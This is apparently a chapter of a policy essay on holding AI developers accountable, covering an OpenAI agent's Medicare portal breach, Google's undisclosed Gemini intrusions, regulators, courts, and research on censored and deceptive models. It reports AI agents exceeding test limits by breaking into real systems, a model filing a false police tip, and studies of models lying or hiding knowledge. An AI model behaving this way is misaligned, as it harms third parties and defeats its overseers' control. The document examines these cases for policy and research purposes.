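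A Chinese developer may thus be accountable, perhaps strictly so, within a political system that is not itself accountable. The party can punish a laboratory for losing control of a model, and it has good reason to. But if the party's leaders want to use AI harmfully, the same disciplinary bodies will punish a laboratory director who refuses.

### A parliament and the Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run its own commands on the server, read parts of internal files and created a small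 test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August while searching old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after discovering it. It emailed an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and officials first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19.

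On October 6 a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. When members asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he replied that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

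The hearing clearly meets the conditions about questions and judgement, but the obligation to explain was weaker. OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, which gave it a strong reason to send somebody senior, but an Australian committee has no practical way to compel a chief executive in San Francisco to appear. Kwon's answer about "people" illustrates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to find out who did what in a large organisation. The public still does not know who at OpenAI decided to wait.

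The hearing also depended on OpenAI's own disclosure. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. Anthropic held the transcripts, so the committee had to rely on his testimony too.

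The consequences were modest at first. Australia's federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations ask officials to "consider" reporting rules and create no new duty by themselves. The government does not plan to bring its AI standards to parliament until 2027, so a company that repeated OpenAI's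 delay in December 2026 would face much the same law as OpenAI did.

OpenAI's behaviour changed sooner than the law did. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors training in real time and had reported another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 29 days. The Hugging Face attack probably explains some of these changes, because OpenAI had tightened its monitoring before the hearing.

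The Australian government also had to answer for its part. In November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. One official had written that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without the government's consent. There can be good reasons for this, such as fixing a security flaw before other hackers learn of it, but the government was also deciding when the public would learn of its own weak security. It still has not released the full review.

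### The press and Google's silence

Google took longer to disclose its own incident. In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test run by Irregular, which also ran the tests behind the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google about the breach at the end of July. Google disclosed nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. By then it was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

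In its defence, Google said that the break-ins had caused no harm and did not warrant publication. It compared them to a "bug bounty", in which companies pay hackers who report flaws. The comparison is poor because those companies invite hackers to look. Google also said that the model stopped each time it realised that the systems were real. If so, Gemini behaved better than Claude Opus 4.7, which carried on. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google also said it had notified the authorities, so it had not hidden the incident from everyone.

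A newspaper can question a company and help its readers judge the answers. It cannot demand documents or ask about incidents it hasn't heard of, and the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity. Still, the Journal got an explanation from Google that the public would not otherwise have had, and no official forum had done so first. The case also shows that accountability is separate from alignment. By Google's account, its model did relatively well, but the company was slower to explain itself than competitors whose models did worse.

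### Regulators and courts

Regulators, unlike journalists, can demand a company's internal records. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on October 15 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, and sought records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach.

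The FTC therefore has the powers that the Australian committee lacked, but its authority over unfair and deceptive business practices covers only part of the problem. The agency could sue a company that advertised its models as safe while hiding evidence that they were not, but it would have a harder case against a company that honestly warned everyone about a dangerous model. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable when the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, which goes well beyond policing advertisements.

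The FTC is also less independent of the government than a court. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that Ferguson sits on a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. Anthropic, which is fighting the same administration in court over its Pentagon blacklisting, might fear that an investigation of its safety record is really a punishment. OpenAI received a similar subpoena, however, which counts against that interpretation. Anthropic's recent record would also justify questions from a neutral regulator. Engadget reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and that one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

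Courts are better protected from political pressure, and people who are harmed can start a case themselves. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its characters. A judge let most of the case go ahead in 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with her and several other families. As a result, no court decided whether the companies had done anything wrong, and evidence that a trial would have made public stayed private.

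That limitation is common in American litigation. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, again without a trial on its liability. The settlement shows that courts can make a developer pay for its conduct, though copyright law is much clearer than the law on an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer.

Public officials can refuse to settle quietly. In mid-October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws over the risks ChatGPT poses to young people and to mental health. They are suing on behalf of the public, and most state attorneys general are elected. But their case, like the families' suits, is about harm to users, so it would not make OpenAI explain its agents' attack on Hugging Face, whose staff were not using an OpenAI product at the time.

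### Voters and the laws they get

Voters cannot remove Sam Altman or Dario Amodei from their jobs. They can influence AI developers only through politicians, who decide whether to pass laws or appoint regulators.

American voters seem to want more control over AI than they have. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted the government to ensure that humans keep control of it. Several states have passed AI laws, and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026.

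| | Date | What it asks of companies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | In force since August 2025 | Do not offer therapy by AI | $10,000 per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
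| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

The accord fails both parts of Bovens's test, because the companies have no legal obligation to do what they promised and face no penalty if they don't. An outside auditor could still find faults, and a company that broke a promise made beside the president might be somewhat embarrassed. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, notes that news of the FTC's investigation came a day after the signing, so the companies were promising to police themselves while a regulator was already looking into them.

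The state laws are enforceable, but the duties they impose are narrower than one would expect from the polls. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers events that kill or injure someone, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it even in its home state. The fines are tiny for companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars. The duty to publish a framework may matter more, because journalists and prosecutors can compare the company's written promise with what it did.

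The federal government has tried to limit even these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Voters could respond in the November 2026 midterm elections, which many observers treated as a kind of referendum on datacentres and AI regulation. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so it is too early to say whether their votes will change any law. Elections are also an imprecise way to judge a developer, because people vote on prices, immigration and other issues as well as AI.

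Australians were at least as wary. In a JWS Research survey in August, before the Medicare breach became public, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has argued that AI companies will not have community support without a "social licence". His government announced mandatory safeguards within about two months of learning of the breach (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026), although the companies involved are American and employ few Australian voters. It was quicker to promise the affected public binding national rules than Washington has been with the American public.

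### China under the same tests

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must register them with the authorities, label AI-generated content and provide a way for users to complain. Since November 2025, companies and agencies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents on their networks within four hours, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Both deadlines are much shorter than OpenAI's 29 days, but the duty falls on whoever runs the network, so it might not cover a developer whose agent broke into somebody else's.

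Grant and Keohane distinguish checks, which require someone's consent before an action, from accountability, in which others judge the action afterwards. Registration before launch is a check. Chinese regulators do both, and their penalties can be severe. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for violating data laws, and also fined two of its leaders. No American AI law carries a penalty of that size. But the agency is also an office of the Communist Party. It investigated Didi for a year without a public hearing, and outsiders had little opportunity to judge whether the punishment was deserved.

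Chinese courts have also protected people from some effects of AI. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. An arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's choice, not an unforeseeable change in circumstances. In 2026 a Hangzhou court ruled in favour of another worker, whose employer had dismissed him for refusing a lower-paid post after AI took over his tasks.

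These rulings are a form of accountability to the people affected, and most American workers could not win such a case, because most states let employers dismiss people for almost any reason. The rulings are weak evidence about developers, though, because the defendants were employers that used AI. The government also wants to prevent unemployment, so the judges were not defying anyone powerful. In an earlier case, a law lecturer in Hangzhou won a case against a wildlife park that required visitors to have their faces scanned. A Uyghur who wanted to sue over the police platform in Xinjiang, however, would need judges willing to rule against a programme that the party's leaders support. In 2017 China's chief justice told judges to resist Western ideas of judicial independence.

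An employee who sees something dangerous inside a Chinese company can report it to the authorities. In 2019 the State Council called for rewards and protection for insiders who report serious violations. Speaking publicly is much riskier. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in an online chat about a new illness. He died of Covid-19 in February. In March investigators sent by the central government found the reprimand improper, and the police withdrew it, but only after his warning had become famous and could no longer help. A Chinese engineer who found an AI model escaping from its tests could reasonably conclude that only a regulator was safe to tell. If the regulator then did nothing, the public might never hear of it.

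American insiders also take risks, usually with their money and careers. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the policy after the news site Vox exposed it. California's law now protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to their managers or the authorities, but it does not protect leaks to journalists. Employees in both countries are therefore best protected when they use official channels. In the United States, however, an employee who goes to the press is more likely to face a lawsuit than police action, and the press can publish the story.

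### Amodei's evaluators and Karpf's reply

Most of these forums learn about a problem when a company tells them or somebody leaks it. The September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* contains a proposal that would help with this. Amodei had concluded that AI was now improving so fast, partly because it was helping to build its own successors, that work on safety could not keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He does not want to halt training, but he wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he proposes three steps:

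- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether it follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

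Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators inside the company could have asked why an internet connection stayed open for three months, or who had decided to keep quiet. They would solve part of the information problem the Australian committee faced.

Five days later, Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the real issue is who decides. He grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that it could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. He thinks that without such backing the evaluators would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company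 collapsed in 2001. One reason he gives is that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic engineers and earns a fifth of their salary will sooner or later apply for a job there. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

Amodei explicitly calls on governments to require other developers to admit evaluators too, so Karpf overstates his case when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The comparison with Arthur Andersen is also somewhat unfair to METR. Enron paid its auditor tens of millions of dollars a year, while METR took no payment for its investigation of OpenAI and published findings that embarrassed the company.

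Karpf is right on the main question. Until a law requires the evaluators, they can ask questions and publish a judgement, but Anthropic can end the arrangement with no penalty except bad publicity. A law could fix this by making access compulsory and giving a regulator the power to act on the evaluators' reports. It would also need to specify who chooses and pays them. Even then, Grant and Keohane's question would remain. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, yet in his plan mostly company leaders and the governments of a few powerful countries decide the pace. Australians, for example, would have to rely on somebody else's evaluators to learn how an American model had affected them.

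### When the harm cannot be undone

A sceptic may object that such accountability comes too late. Bovens describes accountability as happening after the fact, as do Grant and Keohane. If an AI system helps to start a pandemic or permanently escapes human control, a parliamentary hearing afterwards will be of little use.

Expecting to answer for their actions deters companies from ordinary harm much more than from the largest kind, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion would gain $1 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the developer's gain. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and it still profits on average from the release. Accountability also won't deter a developer that doesn't believe in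 the danger.

The objection is right that accountability for a catastrophe cannot be the main protection against it. Preventing irreversible harm requires earlier checks, such as a regulator's approval before release. But a forum can also judge carelessness before it leads to disaster. The Medicare breach did little damage, yet Australian politicians still demanded an explanation and began drafting rules. If legislators and regulators treat every near miss this way, developers have a reason to be careful years before a model is capable of something worse. Legislators and regulators can only respond to near misses they hear about, so a duty to report them may be more useful than a larger fine.

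### Secret and rushed projects

Accountability can also disappear from a country that normally has it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the proposal that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of a race believe that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage, and that the United States should be first because it is a liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman accept both ideas for the sake of argument, but point out that the few people who controlled such a system would also have a decisive advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup easier. Because a race demands speed and secrecy, those people would also have built the system without any public input.

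The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, shows how secrecy can prevent a forum from holding a project to account. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee that looked for waste in military spending, began asking about an enormous plant in Washington State. The secretary of war told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. He learned the details only in April 1945, after he became president.

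The United States has since created forums with access to secrets, including the intelligence committees of Congress and a special court for surveillance. They are better than nothing, but their record is not reassuring. The court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the committees knew about it. The programme ended only after Snowden's leak.

This is a serious problem for people who favour an American lead on the grounds that American institutions are accountable. If the lead requires a secret national project, courts, reporters and voters will have little power over the people running it, and the reason for preferring them to their Chinese counterparts becomes much weaker. The argument has limits. Katzke and Futerman object to a race to superintelligence, which they distinguish from an effort to stay generally ahead in technology. Anthropic's proposals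 in *2028*, such as tighter export controls, concern commercial companies that can still face subpoenas and lawsuits. The proposals would not require secrecy at first, but the more military value a government sees in the leading models, the harder it will be for those companies to tell the public what the models have done.

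## Whether one kind of safety is evidence of another

Someone who makes the safer-hands argument can accept that competence, intent and accountability are different and still reply that they usually occur together. On this view, a free press catches engineers' mistakes as well as politicians' lies, and a government that makes its AI lie to citizens will end up with AI that lies to everyone. If that is right, good evidence for one claim is also evidence for the others. But this is a causal claim, so supporting it requires a mechanism by which one quality produces another, and cases in which that happened.

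### A free press and better engineering

An online discussion, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, compares Chinese and American control of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental tasks. One commenter argues that Chinese censorship makes the world less likely to hear about "warning shots", smaller accidents that may come before a large one. The commenter also thinks American courts, journalists and voters encourage better regulation.

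The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument of this kind about famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Elections and hostile newspapers give a government a motive to prevent famine, and the government also learns from the newspapers where people are going hungry. China had neither during its famine of 1958 to 1961, which Sen thought killed close to 30 million people. Local officials reported false harvest figures, and the leaders in Beijing believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

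Sen also saw the limits of this protection. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused more extra deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine had caused in total. The press covers famines but seldom covers chronic hunger. If AI is similar, the press will do more about an agent that breaks into a company than about models that are slowly becoming less truthful in their own records.

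Nuclear accidents are a closer parallel because they involve engineers who may or may not learn from mistakes. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people away, mostly without telling them why, and did not admit the accident until 1989.

Ignored warnings contributed to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Three years earlier, physicists starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania had noticed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. According to a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, the chief designer promised changes but made none, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Soviet officials at first blamed the disaster mostly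 on Chernobyl's operators. They modified the other reactors of that type only after the explosion was known worldwide.

Reporters covered the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 as it happened. President Carter appointed a commission, which held public hearings and published its findings within seven months. It criticised the plant's owner, the manufacturer and the regulator. The regulator then demanded better training and control rooms. The power companies, fearing that another accident could end the industry, set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults.

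But American openness had not prevented the accident. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators had wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company in memos to warn other plants. The warning never reached Three Mile Island, where operators made the same mistake. OpenAI's early warnings about its agents got lost in much the same way before the attack on Hugging Face. Reporters can cover an accident after it happens, but they seldom hear about internal memos in time to help prevent one.

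The Soviet comparison also exaggerates the effect of the political system, because Kyshtym was a weapons plant and Three Mile Island was a civilian power plant. Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, staff at Windscale, in England, discovered a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for bombs. The British public soon knew about the fire, and the government banned the sale of local milk. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, which stayed secret until 1988. Britain was far more open about this military accident than the Soviet Union was about Kyshtym, though far less open than the United States was about Three Mile Island.

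### Chinese coal mines

A state without free elections can also greatly reduce accidents. Official figures for China's coal mines show 6,995 deaths in 2002 and 333 in 2018, although output more than doubled. Deaths per million tonnes fell 98%, from 4.94 to 0.093. The central government closed thousands of small mines, strengthened inspection and based local officials' promotions partly on the number of accident deaths in their areas.

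Some of the reported improvement may be false. Fisman and Wang (2017) found that reported deaths clustered just below the "death ceilings" that Beijing set for each province, which suggests that officials altered the numbers. But it would be hard to hide more than 6,000 deaths a year, so most of the fall is probably real. China's death rate was still higher than that of the United States, which was about 0.02 in 2018, although a larger share of American coal comes from surface mines, which are safer.

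The Chinese government did this without voters forcing it to. Local officials answered to party leaders, who wanted fewer deaths and could count them. The same method would be harder to apply to AI, because deaths are easier to count than cases where a model hides an ability or forges its records. Officials judged by the number of reported AI incidents could also reduce that number by not looking for incidents.

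Accountability therefore seems to help most after a highly visible accident, and strict supervision from above can sometimes have the same effect. Accountability gives American developers some advantage on average, but it cannot explain differences between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because all three face the same courts and press.

### A ruling party's fear of losing control

A government with bad intentions could still be careful about misalignment, because it needs machines that follow its orders. Victor Shih, who studies Chinese politics at the University of California, San Diego, made this case in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. He cited a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who oversees science and technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China should invest in AI but could not go all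 out without knowing what the brakes were.

Shih thinks the Communist Party fears that somebody, abroad or in its own ranks, will use AI to take away its power, and that it therefore considers the ability to stop an AI as important as the AI itself. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power. He also expects the party to want such people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI.

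Military history provides some evidence that this kind of fear changes what rulers do. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) describes how Saddam Hussein restricted his officers' training and communications to prevent a coup, even while Iraq was at war with Iran. He relaxed these restrictions only after years of poor results. A ruler who will weaken his own army to keep control of it may also accept slower progress in AI for the same reason.

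The controls Shih describes are for a different danger, however. When Patel asked what would make the team shut a model down, Shih gave the example of a model spreading material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could stop it. Someone trained to spot forbidden topics might not notice an agent copying itself to another computer. The ability to switch a model off would still be valuable, but only if somebody recognised the problem in time.

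Fear of losing power can also make a government hurry. Shih says that Xi Jinping cares about technology mainly because he wants to win the competition with the United States. Hanania, an American commentator, asked in September 2026 why a state so willing to suppress potential harms was not already trying to slow AI research. China's leaders may think the danger is distant, or they may trust their ability to stop the research if they need to. So far, their fear seems to have led them to supervise AI research more than delay it.

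Leaders who are willing to stop a dangerous project can do so only if they find out about it, and officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news, as China's false harvest reports showed. Shih's account gives mixed evidence on whether bad news reaches Xi. He says that Xi purges officials who stall and that nobody would dare contradict him in the small groups where he now makes most decisions. But he also says that experts talk to the top leaders all the time, and that those who lecture to the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, face unscripted questions.

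A general warning about misalignment could probably reach Xi through these experts. News that a prized laboratory had lost control of a model would be less likely to reach him, because someone would have to report their own failure, and Chinese reporting channels offer little protection to anyone who goes public when officials do nothing. Bad intent is thus poor evidence of careless engineering. It gives a government a reason to want control of its AI, but the fear that keeps the government in power may also stop people from telling it about failures.

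### Training models to censor

Political control could also make the models themselves less honest. Chinese rules require developers to keep their models' answers within political limits, so a developer may reward a model for denying things it has learned are true. The model might then pick up a general habit of lying when a lie suits its trainers, and become better at it. If such a model later developed aims of its own, it might be more willing and able to hide them.

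Censored models do state falsehoods about things they know. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, put 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the relevant facts. After training that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%, so it must already have known many of the facts it had left out. (The questions were ones that the larger model had answered especially badly, so these results exaggerate how often such models mislead people about China.)

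There is also evidence that bad behaviour learned in one subject can spread to others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on wrong answers in narrow fields and then tested their honesty under pressure. Training on wrong medical answers reduced one Meta model's honesty score from 55.1 to 38. When only 1% of the training examples were bad, honesty fell by 25% in an Alibaba model and by 8% in the Meta model. In one case, however, training on wrong mathematics made the Meta model more honest on a test of disinformation.

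These experiments did not involve political censorship, which may have a different effect. One proposed explanation for emergent misalignment, described in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), is that training changes the "character" a model has learned to play. A model trained to give dangerous medical advice may learn to play someone malicious, whereas one trained to repeat official slogans may learn to play a cautious official. The same paper predicts that training models to deny having preferences will make them more generally dishonest. If this is right, the problem is not limited to countries with political censorship.

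A study of DeepSeek's R1 comes closer to the hypothesis. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that 19% of the code R1 wrote had security flaws when the request gave no political context. The figure was 27.2% for the same programming tasks when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate certain words with bad things, but says it cannot establish the cause.

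CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of context, with 250 responses for each, so chance alone would produce some large differences. Chance is a less convincing explanation for why mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong in each case made the code significantly worse. Even if political training caused the effect, the flaws increased when sensitive words appeared, which is different from R1 becoming careless or dishonest about everything.

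Other evidence suggests that the damage is mostly limited to political topics. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovakia-based institute that studies Asia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers, even when the question was about a country like Estonia. Answers about food, geography and most economic matters were normal, except when the question was about Taiwan. CEIAS ran each question once in each language through an intermediary service and used Claude to score the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

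Censorship does not seem to have made the models skilled liars. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models trained to lie often do little to conceal it, which suggests their lying is not very strategic. In LieCraft, a hidden-role game, older models from Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly deceived better than any of the Chinese models.

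Results on general tests of deception don't split clearly by country either. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deceived in 6%, 49% and 90% of runs, and China's GLM-5.2 did so in 78%. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) and *AgentDecept* (2026) also found large differences between models from the same country.

Researchers would learn more by taking two copies of one model, training only one to censor, and testing both for deception on subjects unrelated to politics. The uncensored copy should receive the same amount of harmless training, since any further training can change a model. Researchers would also need to check that the censored copy had learned the truth, because political bias can come from the text a model is trained on. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media had entered AI training data, and that GPT-4o and Claude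 Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, which presumably neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted.

The hypothesis is plausible and worth testing, but for now it is not a good reason to assume that a Chinese model is more likely to deceive its developer.

### The halo effect

People may see closer links between the three qualities than exist. Our impression of someone in one respect, good or bad, tends to shift our opinion of them in others the same way. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. Ratings of physique correlated with ratings of intelligence at 0.31 and of leadership at 0.39. He thought these correlations were too high to reflect only real links between the men's qualities.

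Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people do not notice this happening. They made two films of a college teacher with a European accent, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to like his looks, mannerisms and accent, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings.

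The same thing could happen when one person judges a developer on all three claims. Somebody who has just read about the camps in Xinjiang may expect DeepSeek's engineers to be careless, and somebody who admires Anthropic for defying the Pentagon may trust its sandboxes more than its record justifies. Their ratings on the three claims would then correlate even if the qualities being rated did not. Having different people judge each claim would help, as would hiding the developers' names from whoever grades the models' behaviour.

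### Who could be trusted with nuclear weapons

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found a similar mixture in an older argument about which countries could safely have nuclear weapons. He published *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* in 1999, the year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Western politicians, experts and journalists commonly gave four reasons why poorer countries should not have them: that these countries could not afford them, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lacked the technical maturity to look after the weapons safely, and that they lacked the political maturity to be trusted with them.

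Technical maturity resembles alignment competence, while political maturity combines intent with accountability. Gusterson answered each argument by pointing to similar problems in the established nuclear powers, including American accidents with nuclear weapons. He thought Western writers were contrasting a rational, disciplined "us" with an impulsive "them" more than comparing records. A reader who accepted that contrast and believed a country's generals were fanatics would easily believe its safety devices were poor too.

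Later events support both Gusterson and the people he criticised. In 2004 A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2007 the American air force flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country by mistake, and nobody realised they were missing for about 36 hours. Khan's confession was good evidence that Pakistan had failed to control its nuclear technology, but not that its warheads were likely to explode by accident.

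Gusterson's analysis is a reason to ask for the accident record and the political record separately. It does not show that all countries are equally safe, because a comparison can flatter the people who make it and still be true.

### How far one claim should move another

Suppose good intentions and competence at alignment are linked, but only moderately. Of 100 developers, 50 have good intentions, and 30 of those (60%) are competent at alignment. The other 50 have bad intentions, and 20 of those (40%) are competent. If we know nothing about a developer, it has a 50% chance of being competent.

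Now we learn that it turned down a very profitable surveillance contract. Say that 90% of well-intentioned developers would do this, and only 10% of the others. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, divides the well-intentioned developers that would refuse by all the developers that would refuse:

P(good intent | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

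The refusal has raised our belief in the developer's good intentions from 50% to 90%. If it tells us about competence only through intent, then:

P(competent | refusal) = (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.58

A 40-point rise in one belief has raised the other by 8 points. To compare this with direct evidence, suppose an outside body also tests whether the developer can keep its agents under control. Competent developers pass 80% of the time and incompetent ones 20%, whatever their intentions.

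| What we know about the developer | Chance that it is competent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| It refused the contract | 58% |
| It passed the test | 80% |
| It refused the contract and passed the test | 85% |
| It failed the test | 20% |
| It refused the contract but failed the test | 26% |

How much the refusal changes the chance of competence depends on how strongly competence is linked to good intentions. If 90% of well-intentioned developers were competent and only 10% of the others, the refusal alone would raise the chance of competence to 82%. If Shih's argument held so strongly that bad intent made developers more careful, with 60% of them competent against 40% of the well-intentioned ones, the refusal would lower the chance to 42%. The nuclear and mining cases don't give exact figures for any of these links, but they are hard to reconcile with a very strong link between accountability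 and competence.

More evidence about a developer's intentions soon stops changing the estimate of its competence. With the original numbers, certainty that its intentions were good would raise the chance that it was competent only to 60%, and certainty that they were bad would lower it only to 40%. Further reports on repression therefore could not bring the estimate below 40%, although a single failed test could.

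## Choosing between developers when the three claims conflict

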